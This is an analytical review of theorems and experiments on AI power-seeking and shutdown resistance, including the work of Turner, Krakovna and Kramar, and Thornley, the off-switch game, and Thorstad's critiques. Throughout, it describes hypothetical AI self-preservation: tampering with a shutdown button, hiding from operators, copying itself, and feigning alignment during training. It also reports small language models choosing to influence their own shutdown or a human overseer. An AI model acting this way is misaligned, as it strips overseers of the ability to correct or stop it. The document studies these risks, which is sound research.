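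In some environments, seeking power in this sense is not the best choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two options. The first lets it reach any of three states where it can stay, and the second lets it reach only two of those three. The first option has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. Yet the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because the first is a detour for an agent that will end up in one of the two shared states. The formula for power also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. By that standard, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, since some policy picks the winning number. The paper therefore gives a second definition, which counts only the policies an agent knows how to find.

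### What "most reward functions" means

The theorems hold even if we don't draw rewards independently. For example, a reward function might give 3 to the off state and 2, 1 and 0 to the rooms. We can assign these four numbers to the four end states in 24 ways. Staying on is optimal in the eighteen that give the 3 to a room, and shutting down is optimal in the six that give it to the off state. When Turner and colleagues write that an action is optimal for "most" reward functions, they mean that, whatever reward function we start from, the action is optimal in at least as many of these rearrangements as the alternative is.

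They prove two main results about optimal policies. The first holds at every discount factor, but it requires the options on one side of the fork to include a step-for-step copy of the options on the other. Our robot's choice doesn't meet that condition, because the rooms are one step further away than the off state. The second result doesn't need the step-for-step match, but it covers only agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. It implies that such agents tend not to settle in any given state, so they tend to avoid the off state, which nothing leads out of. With γ near 0, the robot would only compare the off state with the corridor, and each would be better for half of the reward functions. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the best move for most reward functions on the game's states is to avoid the nearby ghost, although most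 of these functions have nothing to do with the usual score.

Turner and colleagues caution that real agents rarely see the whole state of the world and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they add that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking policies take power from others. The count also gives every rearranged reward function equal weight, although designers usually try to choose a good one.

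### Choosers that don't maximise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. It considers any procedure that chooses an outcome based on adjustable parameters, such as a utility function or the reward that developers use in training. A procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another.

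More exactly, let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and θ the parameters. The procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for every θ that makes A more likely than B, there are n ways of rearranging θ that make B more likely than A, and no two of these rearrangements ever produce the same setting, even from different θ. Then, among all the rearrangements of any θ, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. The proof matches every setting that favours A with n settings that favour B, without using any setting twice. For the robot, A is the off state and B is the set of three rooms. If the off state has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of any room sends the robot to that room, so n is 3. The theorem also settles a conjecture from the earlier paper, that a side of the fork with 500 times as many options is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

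Optimality matters little here, as we can see by making the robot's choices noisy. Suppose it picks each end state with a probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the state's reward and T sets the amount of noise. The table shows the chance that the robot ends up switched off when the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 are assigned to the four end states, one to each. Each column covers six of the 24 possible assignments.

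| How the robot chooses | Off has reward 3 | Off has reward 2 | Off has reward 1 | Off has reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best end state | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy, T = 1 | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| Noisier, T = 3 | 38% | 28% | 20% | 14% |
| Picks an end state at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Tosses a coin at the fork | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always switches off | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

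With T = 1, the robot is more likely to stay on than to switch off in 18 of the 24 arrangements, the same number as for the perfect maximiser. With T = 3, it is more likely to stay on in all 24, even when being off carries the highest reward. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, including procedures that accept anything good enough and even ones that choose the outcome with the lowest utility.

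The robots in the last three rows ignore reward. A robot that picks an end state at random usually stays on, because three of the four end states are rooms. A robot that always switches off isn't retargetable, since changing its rewards doesn't affect what it does. A robot that tosses a coin at the fork switches off half the time, because it chooses between two actions instead of four outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the difference between random actions and random outcomes by contrasting turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a randomly chosen destination. The theorem is therefore about agents that can pick a distant outcome and reach it. Instead of perfect optimisation, it assumes competence, which is roughly what Bostrom's version of the argument already assumed.

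Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player collects keys, swords and other treasure while avoiding deadly traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever rewards it is given. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores well enough that changing the value of the items should change where it goes. Developers want this flexibility because it lets them train an agent for whatever task they choose. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that the link from flexibility to real-world power-seeking is speculative, and they list cases in which their results would be irrelevant or no cause for concern. An AI might be aligned with human interests and keep itself running for our benefit, its choices might not be retargetable, or they might be retargetable only over immediate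 actions.

The theorem also doesn't establish which parameters a real system will have. It shows that fewer parameter settings lead to shutdown than avoid it, but connecting that result to the systems developers will actually produce requires a further argument.

### Goals that fit the training

Developers train a system rather than picking its goals at random, and training rules out many goals that would have led to bad behaviour during training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether trained systems would still tend to avoid shutdown.

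Krakovna and Kramar divide states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. A goal is training-compatible if everything the agent did in training was optimal for that goal. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level fit that training equally well as goals. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

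Suppose the robot never encountered the fork in training, and nothing beyond the fork leads back to a state it visited in training. Its behaviour in training then places no limits on the rewards of the four end states. Swapping the reward of the off state with that of a room gives another goal that fits the training just as well, so the earlier counting argument still applies. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep returning to, and γ is high enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. This minimum is three quarters with three rooms and 99% with 99 rooms.

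This model is even less favourable to shutdown than the previous ones, because the robot collects the off state's reward only once. With γ = 0.9, a room two steps away is worth nine times as much as an off state with the same reward, so the robot would switch itself off only if the off state's reward were at least nine times that of every room.

The fraction is a share of goals, and Krakovna and Kramar turn it into a probability by assuming that training picks one of the compatible goals at random, with each equally likely. They list this among the simplifications they would like others to relax. The rest are that the agent learns a goal at all, that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, that γ is high, and that the new situation is completely cut off from the old ones.

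### How much a safe goal has to contain

The theorems so far treat goals as arbitrary wherever nothing constrains them. Another approach is to ask how much information about human preferences a goal must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on that amount. In its model, a designer's preferences over outcomes are too complex to write down, so the designer gives the agent a proxy, a simpler reward function that approximates them. The agent learns how the world works and then follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy is consequentialist, which here means that it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about.

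Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. A humanoid robot moving its joints at random will fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but leaves the world much as it was. A superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary reward function will rearrange the world as far as it can to suit that function, and people will probably hate the result. An agent's performance is catastrophic if it falls below some threshold between the levels of these two robots, so random behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence.

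The main theorem states that a proxy can keep the agent's performance above the threshold only if it contains at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about the designer's true preferences. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the threshold is from what arbitrary goals achieve (technically, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins), and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because the designer can't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy must contain a long list of safe fallbacks.

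Whether the bound can be met in practice depends on the numbers. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best possible outcome scores 1, the corresponding figure for arbitrary goals is 0.01, and no particular outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs about 2.3 billion bits, or nearly 300 megabytes. Collecting that much from human judgements would be a large project, but a possible one. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures, in which describing one outcome of running a company's software might take terabytes and the list of fallbacks might include millions or billions of outcomes. These are rough illustrations, and the theorem's practical importance depends on them.

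The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so learning that people dislike one blackout wouldn't help in judging a slightly different one. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Human preferences surely have more structure. Both versions also assume that what people want is unrelated to what the agent can bring about, and that the proxy stays fixed while the agent learns about the world. Developers of most current AI products train a system, freeze it and then release it. Marklund and colleagues leave open what happens with such a system, since it isn't explicitly maximising anything once it is in use.

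Unlike the results on retargetability, this one depends on strong optimisation. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy with very little information about human preferences can do better than ignorant behaviour if the agent stays close enough to a harmless starting policy. So an agent that chooses noisily among outcomes still tends to avoid shutdown, but the argument that it will cause a catastrophe no longer holds.

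### Useful, pursued and catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that none of this supports the conclusion that matters, that many agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Bostrom goes from the claim that certain means are useful for many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad treats these as separate claims, and treats the conclusion about disempowerment as a third. Money would help with many of his own goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An AI may also have several goals, in which case the fact that power helps with one of them doesn't settle what it will do.

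This is a good objection to Bostrom's wording, but it has less force against the theorems. A reward function over all states covers everything the agent cares about. If the robot cares about doing what its operators ask, that is part of its reward function, and the optimal policy takes it into account. An optimal agent in these models does whatever is best for all its values together, so it pursues whatever is most useful to it overall. The remaining dispute is about which reward functions real systems are likely to have, and in particular whether they will include anything like Thorstad's scruples.

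Thorstad's third claim is harder for the theorists to establish. Turner and colleagues prove results about avoiding shutdown, which matters most if a system is already doing something terrible that people want to stop. Their results don't show that a system would start doing such a thing. Power in their sense is a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and he points out that an agent could want it to benefit humanity or save the whales.

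People who worry about AI usually fill this gap by arguing that its goals will differ badly from ours. Thorstad accepts that developers sometimes reward the wrong thing and that goals sometimes carry over wrongly to new situations. But he thinks the known examples are too mild, and often involve systems too simple, to support predictions of catastrophe. He once asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange illustrates his point that a modern system can recognise a bad way of achieving a goal without anyone having written the exception into its instructions, though a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act.

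### Dreamland

One of Thorstad's objections is about what the theorems count. Suppose we replace the robot's off state with a network of nine connected states called Dreamland. The robot can move freely among them but can never leave, and all it can do there is count sheep. There are now twelve end states, nine of them in Dreamland. If we assign any twelve different rewards to these states in every possible way, the highest reward is in Dreamland in three quarters of the assignments. Most reward functions used to lead the robot to avoid being switched off, but most now lead it to enter Dreamland and stay there.

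Thorstad offers the theorists two responses. They could accept the result, but then developers could easily remove the threat by giving dangerous systems a large enough Dreamland. Or they could reply that a clever agent would see that all nine states are much the same and value them alike. He has some sympathy for this reply, but he thinks it gives up the kind of argument, based on counting states, that made shutdown look unattractive.

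The second reply seems right, and the theorists can rescue part of the argument by counting differently. In one of their *Montezuma's Revenge* examples, Turner and Tadepalli assign rewards to the items the player is carrying, so two screens with the same items have the same reward. Similarly, if the robot's goals concern features of the outside world, the nine dream states share all the features that matter and count as one option, just as the off state did. The three rooms still count as three options if they differ in a way that matters to the robot's goals. But the count, and therefore the conclusion, now depends on an assumption about which features matter to an AI's goals, which the theorems had seemed to avoid.

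### Do rearranged rewards tell us anything?

Even if we agree on what to count, it isn't obvious why the count should predict behaviour, since an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearranged versions of them. The count might matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those versions, but Thorstad doubts this for any system that learns reasonably well. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives us someone who robs old ladies, but it isn't a matter of luck that Thorstad turned out otherwise. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, yet it hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime.

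Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers will try to specify good rewards, but they suspect it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. We can put numbers on the disagreement by treating the count as a starting point that training has to overcome. Suppose training makes each arrangement that ranks the off state first 27 times as likely as each of the others. With three rooms, the robot will then accept shutdown 90% of the time. With 300 rooms and the same factor, it will accept shutdown about 8% of the time.

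So the number of tempting outcomes matters if training has to deal with each one separately. If training instead teaches the robot something general, such as to stop when its operators ask, the number of rooms is irrelevant because the lesson covers 300 as easily as three. Thorstad's example of the old lady assumes that training teaches such a lesson, while the theorems assume that it doesn't, since none of them models how an agent learns its values.

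Krakovna and Kramar's result depends on the same issue. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to their assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely. Someone who finds another person's pet albino snake unattended may never have faced that choice before, but they walk away because they have learned not to steal. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, an AI that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have learned nothing about stealing albino snakes, and each extra thing it could do with the snake would make it less likely to walk away. Current systems instead learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them fairly reliably to new cases. Thorstad makes a related objection that Thornley's theorem about agents that can influence their own shutdown button is missing assumptions.

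This objection is partly convincing. No two states of the world are exactly alike, so in one sense every real situation is new, and in Krakovna and Kramar's model one state can't resemble another. But the CoinRun agent also generalised from features of its training, and it picked the wrong feature. The worry is still justified if training leaves real doubt about how a system will treat shutdown in circumstances unlike those it has met. Thorstad finds it reasonable to worry that current training gives systems too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks. We have to determine how much doubt there is by studying real systems, including through experiments on whether language models resist shutdown, rather than inferring it from the proportion n/(n + 1).

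Another reply relies on the effects of training rather than on counting reward functions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could strengthen goals that lead to power-seeking. Suppose a system already has an ambitious goal that its developers would reject, and understands that they will penalise it for misbehaving. It will behave well during training to avoid the penalties, and the high rewards it earns will reinforce the goal that motivated the good behaviour. Once it notices that training is over, it can seek power more openly. Such a goal would be training-compatible in Krakovna and Kramar's sense, and the argument gives a reason to think it more likely than it would be under a random draw. But the argument works only if the system has the ambitious goal before the reinforcement starts and knows a good deal about its own situation.

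### Weaker forms of convergence

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow defends a more modest version of instrumental convergence. According to Thorstad, Gallow's formal work also finds that very intelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but Gallow denies that this leads to disempowering people. Removing people might close off options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with. An agent can also tend to preserve its options without tending to make them as secure as possible. The robot at the fork has a reason to choose the corridor, but that isn't necessarily a reason to bolt the doors so that nobody can close a room.

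Gallow also argues that under three constraints on what we may assume about an agent's desires, few goals remain instrumentally convergent, and that we can't show an agent will seek power in any troubling sense without assuming more about what it wants. Dreamland and the albino snake also suggest that the theorems don't predict behaviour from almost no assumptions about motives, as they seemed to. In each case the prediction depends on a choice about which outcomes count as different or which goals are likely.

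*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to the original thesis, though it doesn't defend the whole argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically risky. It argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that the claim often helps little with prediction, because in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by how much power they offer. One option might bring more money and another more allies, and which is more useful depends on what the agent wants. The thesis predicts more when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. On this view, the thesis could predict little about the everyday choices of AI systems and still be informative about a system that had a real opportunity to take control.

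## Agents whose preferences are incomplete

In the power-seeking theorems, the robot at the fork compares being off with each of the rooms, and either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences may neither prefer either option nor be indifferent. Thornley, who disputes the money-pump argument for completeness, wants developers to train agents to lack both preference and indifference between stopping early and stopping late, so that they have no reason to interfere with their shutdown.

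### Why complete preferences make shutdown difficult

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing, even when they have to give something up to do so.

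The first theorem concerns an agent that can influence the button. Say there is a 50% chance that someone will press it if the agent leaves it alone, a 10% chance if the agent tries to prevent this, and a 90% chance if the agent tries to bring it about. Thorstad lists six assumptions behind the result:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
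- If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
- It predicts what it will choose later and works backwards from there.
- It cares about what follows from tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it has the opposite preference. By the last assumption, its three actions differ only in the chance that the button stays unpressed, which is 90%, 50% or 10%. By the third assumption, an agent that would rather keep running wants that chance to be as high as possible, and one that would rather stop wants it as low as possible.

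So the agent will leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two prospects. The second theorem is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Completeness matters because an agent with complete preferences can lack a preference only by being exactly indifferent. Imagine a delivery robot that is indifferent between stopping at noon with five parcels delivered and running until six o'clock with nine delivered. It would prefer six parcels by noon to five, and therefore also to nine by six o'clock. If it could deliver the extra parcel by noon, it would then have a reason to get its button pressed at that time. A useful delivery robot has to care about single parcels, so it will hardly ever be exactly indifferent. The third theorem is that patience trades off against safety, since a more patient agent will give up more now to influence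 the button.

Some researchers have tried to keep complete preferences and make the agent indifferent to shutdown. Their method, utility indifference, adds a correction to the utility function so that shutting down is always worth as much as carrying on. An agent with this correction acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no reason to keep its shutdown button working. The details of the correction also matter. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple version in which the agent, on shutdown, receives the utility it expected once it had reached the situation where the button is pressed. The agent may still avoid that situation or turn itself into an agent without a button.

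Thorstad doubts that the first theorem describes the case people worry about, because it covers what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when asked. A request changes the agent's beliefs, because it is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous. It also changes the meaning of tampering, because disabling the shutdown button after someone has asked you to shut down shows disregard for their wishes. An agent that cares about those wishes will violate the sixth assumption.

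Thornley argues that it would be hard to directly train an aversion to tampering. Thorstad replies that developers would need to do so only if the agent were already inclined to ignore people's emphatic warnings, and nobody has shown that it would be. This seems right as an objection to using the theorem as evidence of catastrophe. But a shutdown button is mainly for cases where training has gone wrong and nobody can count on the agent to respect requests. Thornley's proposal is meant to work even in those cases.

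### Preferring only between runs of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a whole history of what the agent does and what happens to it, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

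Under POST, the delivery robot prefers delivering six parcels by noon to five by noon, and nine by six o'clock to eight by six o'clock. It has no preference between any noon history and any six o'clock history, even if one of them gains an extra parcel. No utility function can represent these preferences, because five by noon and six by noon would both need the same utility as nine by six o'clock, but six by noon must have a higher utility than five by noon.

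*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and has no preference between them if it would choose at random. This raises the worry that an agent trained to choose at random between short and long runs will also choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it.

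Their answer is that outside training an agent never directly chooses how long it runs, only actions that make various lengths more or less likely. Thornley proves that POST, together with some further conditions, implies a principle he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximises expected utility while treating the probability of each length as fixed, so it won't accept a loss to make a longer or shorter run more likely.

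Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operators will stop the delivery robot at noon. If it leaves the switch alone, it will deliver five parcels by noon, or nine if it runs until six. Tampering with the switch takes as long as one delivery, which leaves four by noon or eight by six, but cuts the chance of a noon shutdown to 10%. An ordinary maximiser expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 7 parcels from leaving the switch alone and 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.6 from tampering, so it tampers. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ keeps the chances at 50% in both calculations. It gets 7 for leaving the switch alone and 6 for tampering, so it doesn't tamper. It would make the same choice whatever the fixed chances were, because tampering means one fewer parcel whether it stops at noon or at six.

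Much of the argument depends on the further conditions. One is that an agent with no preference between two prospects won't give anything up to shift probability from one to the other. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that violates this to a person who freely decides to settle a question by tossing a coin, and then pays to bias the coin. They expect training to remove such self-defeating behaviour. Another condition is that the agent never chooses a prospect when it prefers another available one. The last is that, instead of resisting shutdown, the agent could always allow it and do at least as well for every possible length of time before shutdown, and better for at least one.

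That last condition will often hold, because hiding from operators or copying oneself to another server takes effort. But it would fail if tampering with the switch let the robot deliver more parcels both by noon and by six, and Neutrality+ would then lead the robot to favour tampering. The design also assumes that a capable agent keeps its preferential gaps, though some theorists argue that it would make contracts that remove them.

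This revises the expected-utility model rather than abandoning it. The agent still has goals, and when choosing between runs of the same length, it pursues them as competently as any maximiser. It differs from a maximiser only in how it treats the timing of its own shutdown, so most of the model's predictions still apply.

### A reward for varying the length

Standard training would not produce such an agent, because one trajectory length usually earns more reward than the others. Thornley and colleagues therefore designed a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). They tested it in gridworlds, small maps of squares where an agent moves around and collects coins. Each run ends after a set number of steps unless the agent moves onto a button that delays the end.

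The agent plays a series of rounds on the same map and can't tell one round from another. In round i, the reward for picking up a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, k is the number of lengths available, and N is the number of earlier rounds in the series of the same length as this one. The most the agent could collect in a round of this length is m, so c/m is the fraction of that maximum it collected, and a longer round has no advantage merely because it offers more coins.

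With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the first factor is 1 in the first round. If the agent takes the long run then, the factor in the second round is about 0.95 for another long run and about 1.05 for a short one. An agent that collects every available coin therefore earns 1.95 over the two rounds by taking the long run both times. It would earn 2.05 by switching, but it can't plan to switch because the rounds look identical to it. Its best option is to choose each length with probability one half in each round, which earns slightly more than 2.00 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy under this reward always chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible at whichever length comes up.

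They measure these two properties separately. For a policy π, with L the length of the run and C the value of the coins collected,

Neutrality(π) = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

Usefulness(π) = Σ Pr(L = l) × E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l)

where both sums run over the possible lengths l. With two lengths, Neutrality is 1 for an agent that chooses each half the time and 0 for one that always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose.

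In the first experiment, the run lasted four steps, and pressing the button added four more. The best coin for a short run was worth 2 and the best for a long run was worth 3. Agents trained on an ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button and took the coin worth 3. Agents trained with DReST pressed it about half the time, taking the 3 when they pressed it and the 2 when they didn't.

Outside a gridworld, developers may not know the most an agent could achieve at each length. To see how much this matters, Thornley and colleagues left out the division by this maximum, m, and varied the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality remained above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. An agent scoring 0.5 chooses the rarer length about one time in nine, so these agents could still strongly favour one length. The team argues that even a biased agent has no good reason to give anything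 up to strengthen its bias, just as someone tossing a biased coin has no good reason to pay to bias it further.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved from a simple lookup-table method to neural networks, which they trained with two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. They tested on maps the agents had not seen in training. A later version, from June 2026, adds two language models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each question gave the model a good and a bad option for a short run, and a good and a bad option for a long one. The test questions came from different kinds of task than the training questions.

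| System | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, one map | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| PPO, new maps | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C, new maps | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Cullen and colleagues were surprised that DReST made their neural-network agents more Useful. The ordinary agents did better than the DReST agents on the training maps but worse on new ones. The team suspects that randomising kept the DReST agents from memorising the training maps.

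These scores show that the models learned the pattern they were rewarded for, but not whether they would make a sacrifice to influence their own shutdown, which is the behaviour that matters. The June version tests this with 500 questions. In each, one option makes a longer run more likely and raises the expected score, but lowers the score for a run of any given length. Training with DReST cut the average probability of choosing that option from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. It was the most likely choice on more than half of the questions before training and on fewer than 1% afterwards. In an earlier test with a smaller Llama model, the equivalent option was to influence a human overseer. The ordinary model chose it 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%.

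This is some evidence that the training carries over from choosing lengths to leaving shutdown alone, since the models had seen no questions about chance during DReST training. But a fully neutral agent would never accept a lower score to influence shutdown, and 23% is well above zero. Control questions also gave mixed results. When influencing shutdown improved the score at every length, Qwen favoured it, as the theory predicts, but Llama remained reluctant. Llama may instead have learned to avoid anything to do with shutdown, which would look similar on most questions. Both models are small, and they answered multiple-choice questions rather than carrying out long tasks with tools.

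### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that Usefulness doesn't show how many coins an agent gives up by being neutral. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 3, and the agent can have the long run by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and gets 3. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 2. Yet both have a Usefulness of 1, since the ordinary agent's score is 3/3 and the neutral agent's is ½ × 1/1 + ½ × 3/3. If the long run yielded 99 coins, the neutral agent would average 50 and still score 1. The higher scores in the table therefore don't mean that DReST agents collected more coins.

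He compares the neutral agent to someone who argues that they shouldn't pay their taxes because they will either go to jail or not, and in each case they would be better off keeping the money. They ignore that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the neutral agent does as well as it can for each length of run, but ignores that it could choose the length.

The team knows that its measure differs from everyday usefulness. Thornley and colleagues considered using the expected number of coins but rejected it, because an agent could then get the top score only by always choosing the longer run. That would be a preference between lengths, which they think might lead an advanced agent to resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues also rely on Thornley's argument about uncertain environments, which is that an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ behaves much like an expected-utility maximiser that is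 certain it can't affect how long it will run, and that such a maximiser could still do most jobs well. They haven't tested this yet, but plan to measure how effectively such agents pursue goals when the score isn't adjusted for length.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Randomising loses the agent many coins in the gridworld because the agent decides how long it runs, whereas in ordinary use the operators mostly decide. If the short and long runs are equally likely whatever the agent does, ordinary and neutral agents both average 2 coins, so neutrality loses nothing. But it does lose coins when prolonging the run is part of doing the job well. Suppose a robot could guarantee the long run by spending 0.2 coins to recharge its battery. An ordinary agent would recharge and get 2.8 coins. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, the neutral agent won't recharge and will still average 2. Unless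 its designers can separate the two kinds of stopping, the unwillingness to spend coins that makes it leave the off switch alone will also make it neglect its battery, a drawback that developers who want long-running agents will notice.

Whether neutrality is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad thinks the case for expecting catastrophic resistance is weak, so he regards neutrality as a precaution with large drawbacks and little support. Cullen and colleagues regard it as a backstop, because even if an agent learned bad preferences between runs of the same length, people could still switch it off as long as it satisfied POST and the other conditions. This helps only if neutrality is easier to train reliably than good goals are. Thornley has suggested two reasons to think it is. The length of a run is easy to observe, so developers can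 reward it accurately, and the condition is simple, so it may carry over to new situations. Llama's behaviour on the control questions gives a small reason to doubt the second.

An agent could also get around the backstop by creating other agents to carry on its work. In a discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a member of the team conceded that POST alone doesn't prevent this. The agent would do it if it looked worthwhile for every length of run. The team member added that exact copies would inherit the original's neutrality, and that people would probably notice, because a neutral agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to delay shutdown by hiding what it was doing.

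### The off-switch game

Thornley's proposal gives up expected utility to make an agent safer, but another well-known proposal relies on expected utility for its safety guarantee. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell described a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human approve it or switch the robot off.

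Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the human. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the correct value and approves only good actions, deferring has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot therefore has a strong reason to keep the off switch working, because the human would use it to prevent a loss of 8.

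In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) states the theorem that deferring is never worse for the robot than its best alternative, provided that the human approves exactly those actions that aren't harmful. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This holds however confident the robot is, though its reason to defer weakens as its confidence grows.

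Now suppose the human errs a fifth of the time, approving a good action with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Deferring is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 8 = 3.2. The robot still defers, but only because it is so unsure whether the action is good.

| Robot's confidence that the action is worth +10 | Act at once | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs a fifth of the time |
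|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 7.04 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A robot that is certain of +10 will not defer to this human, because it expects that her intervention could only lower the payoff. With these numbers, it stops deferring once its confidence passes about 76%. Overruling her does no harm if the robot is right, but people want an off switch for when it is confident and wrong, and the robot then has no reason within the game to leave the switch alone.

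Neth shows that even a small rate of misleading answers can make a robot do better by acting without asking. In his example, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, Rob does better by booking without asking. Her answers might mislead him because she is hard to hear, lying, bargaining or deceiving herself. Designers could make Rob believe that people never send misleading signals, but such a robot would be badly equipped for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

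Rob still values information in this example. Hearing Alice's answer and then deciding for himself could never make him worse off in expectation. But with a 2% error rate, he would book the hotel whatever she said. Deferring means acting on her answer whatever it is, and the value-of-information theorem doesn't support that.

His other reasons concern the robot's own reasoning. The argument for deferring resembles a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, which shows that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off in expectation. Good's theorem assumes that the agent is certain to update by conditionalisation, which means adopting its earlier probabilities conditional on what it has learned. But conditionalising exactly is computationally intractable, and any physical machine can malfunction. An advanced AI should therefore give some probability to updating wrongly,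 and in some situations refusing free information would then maximise its expected utility.

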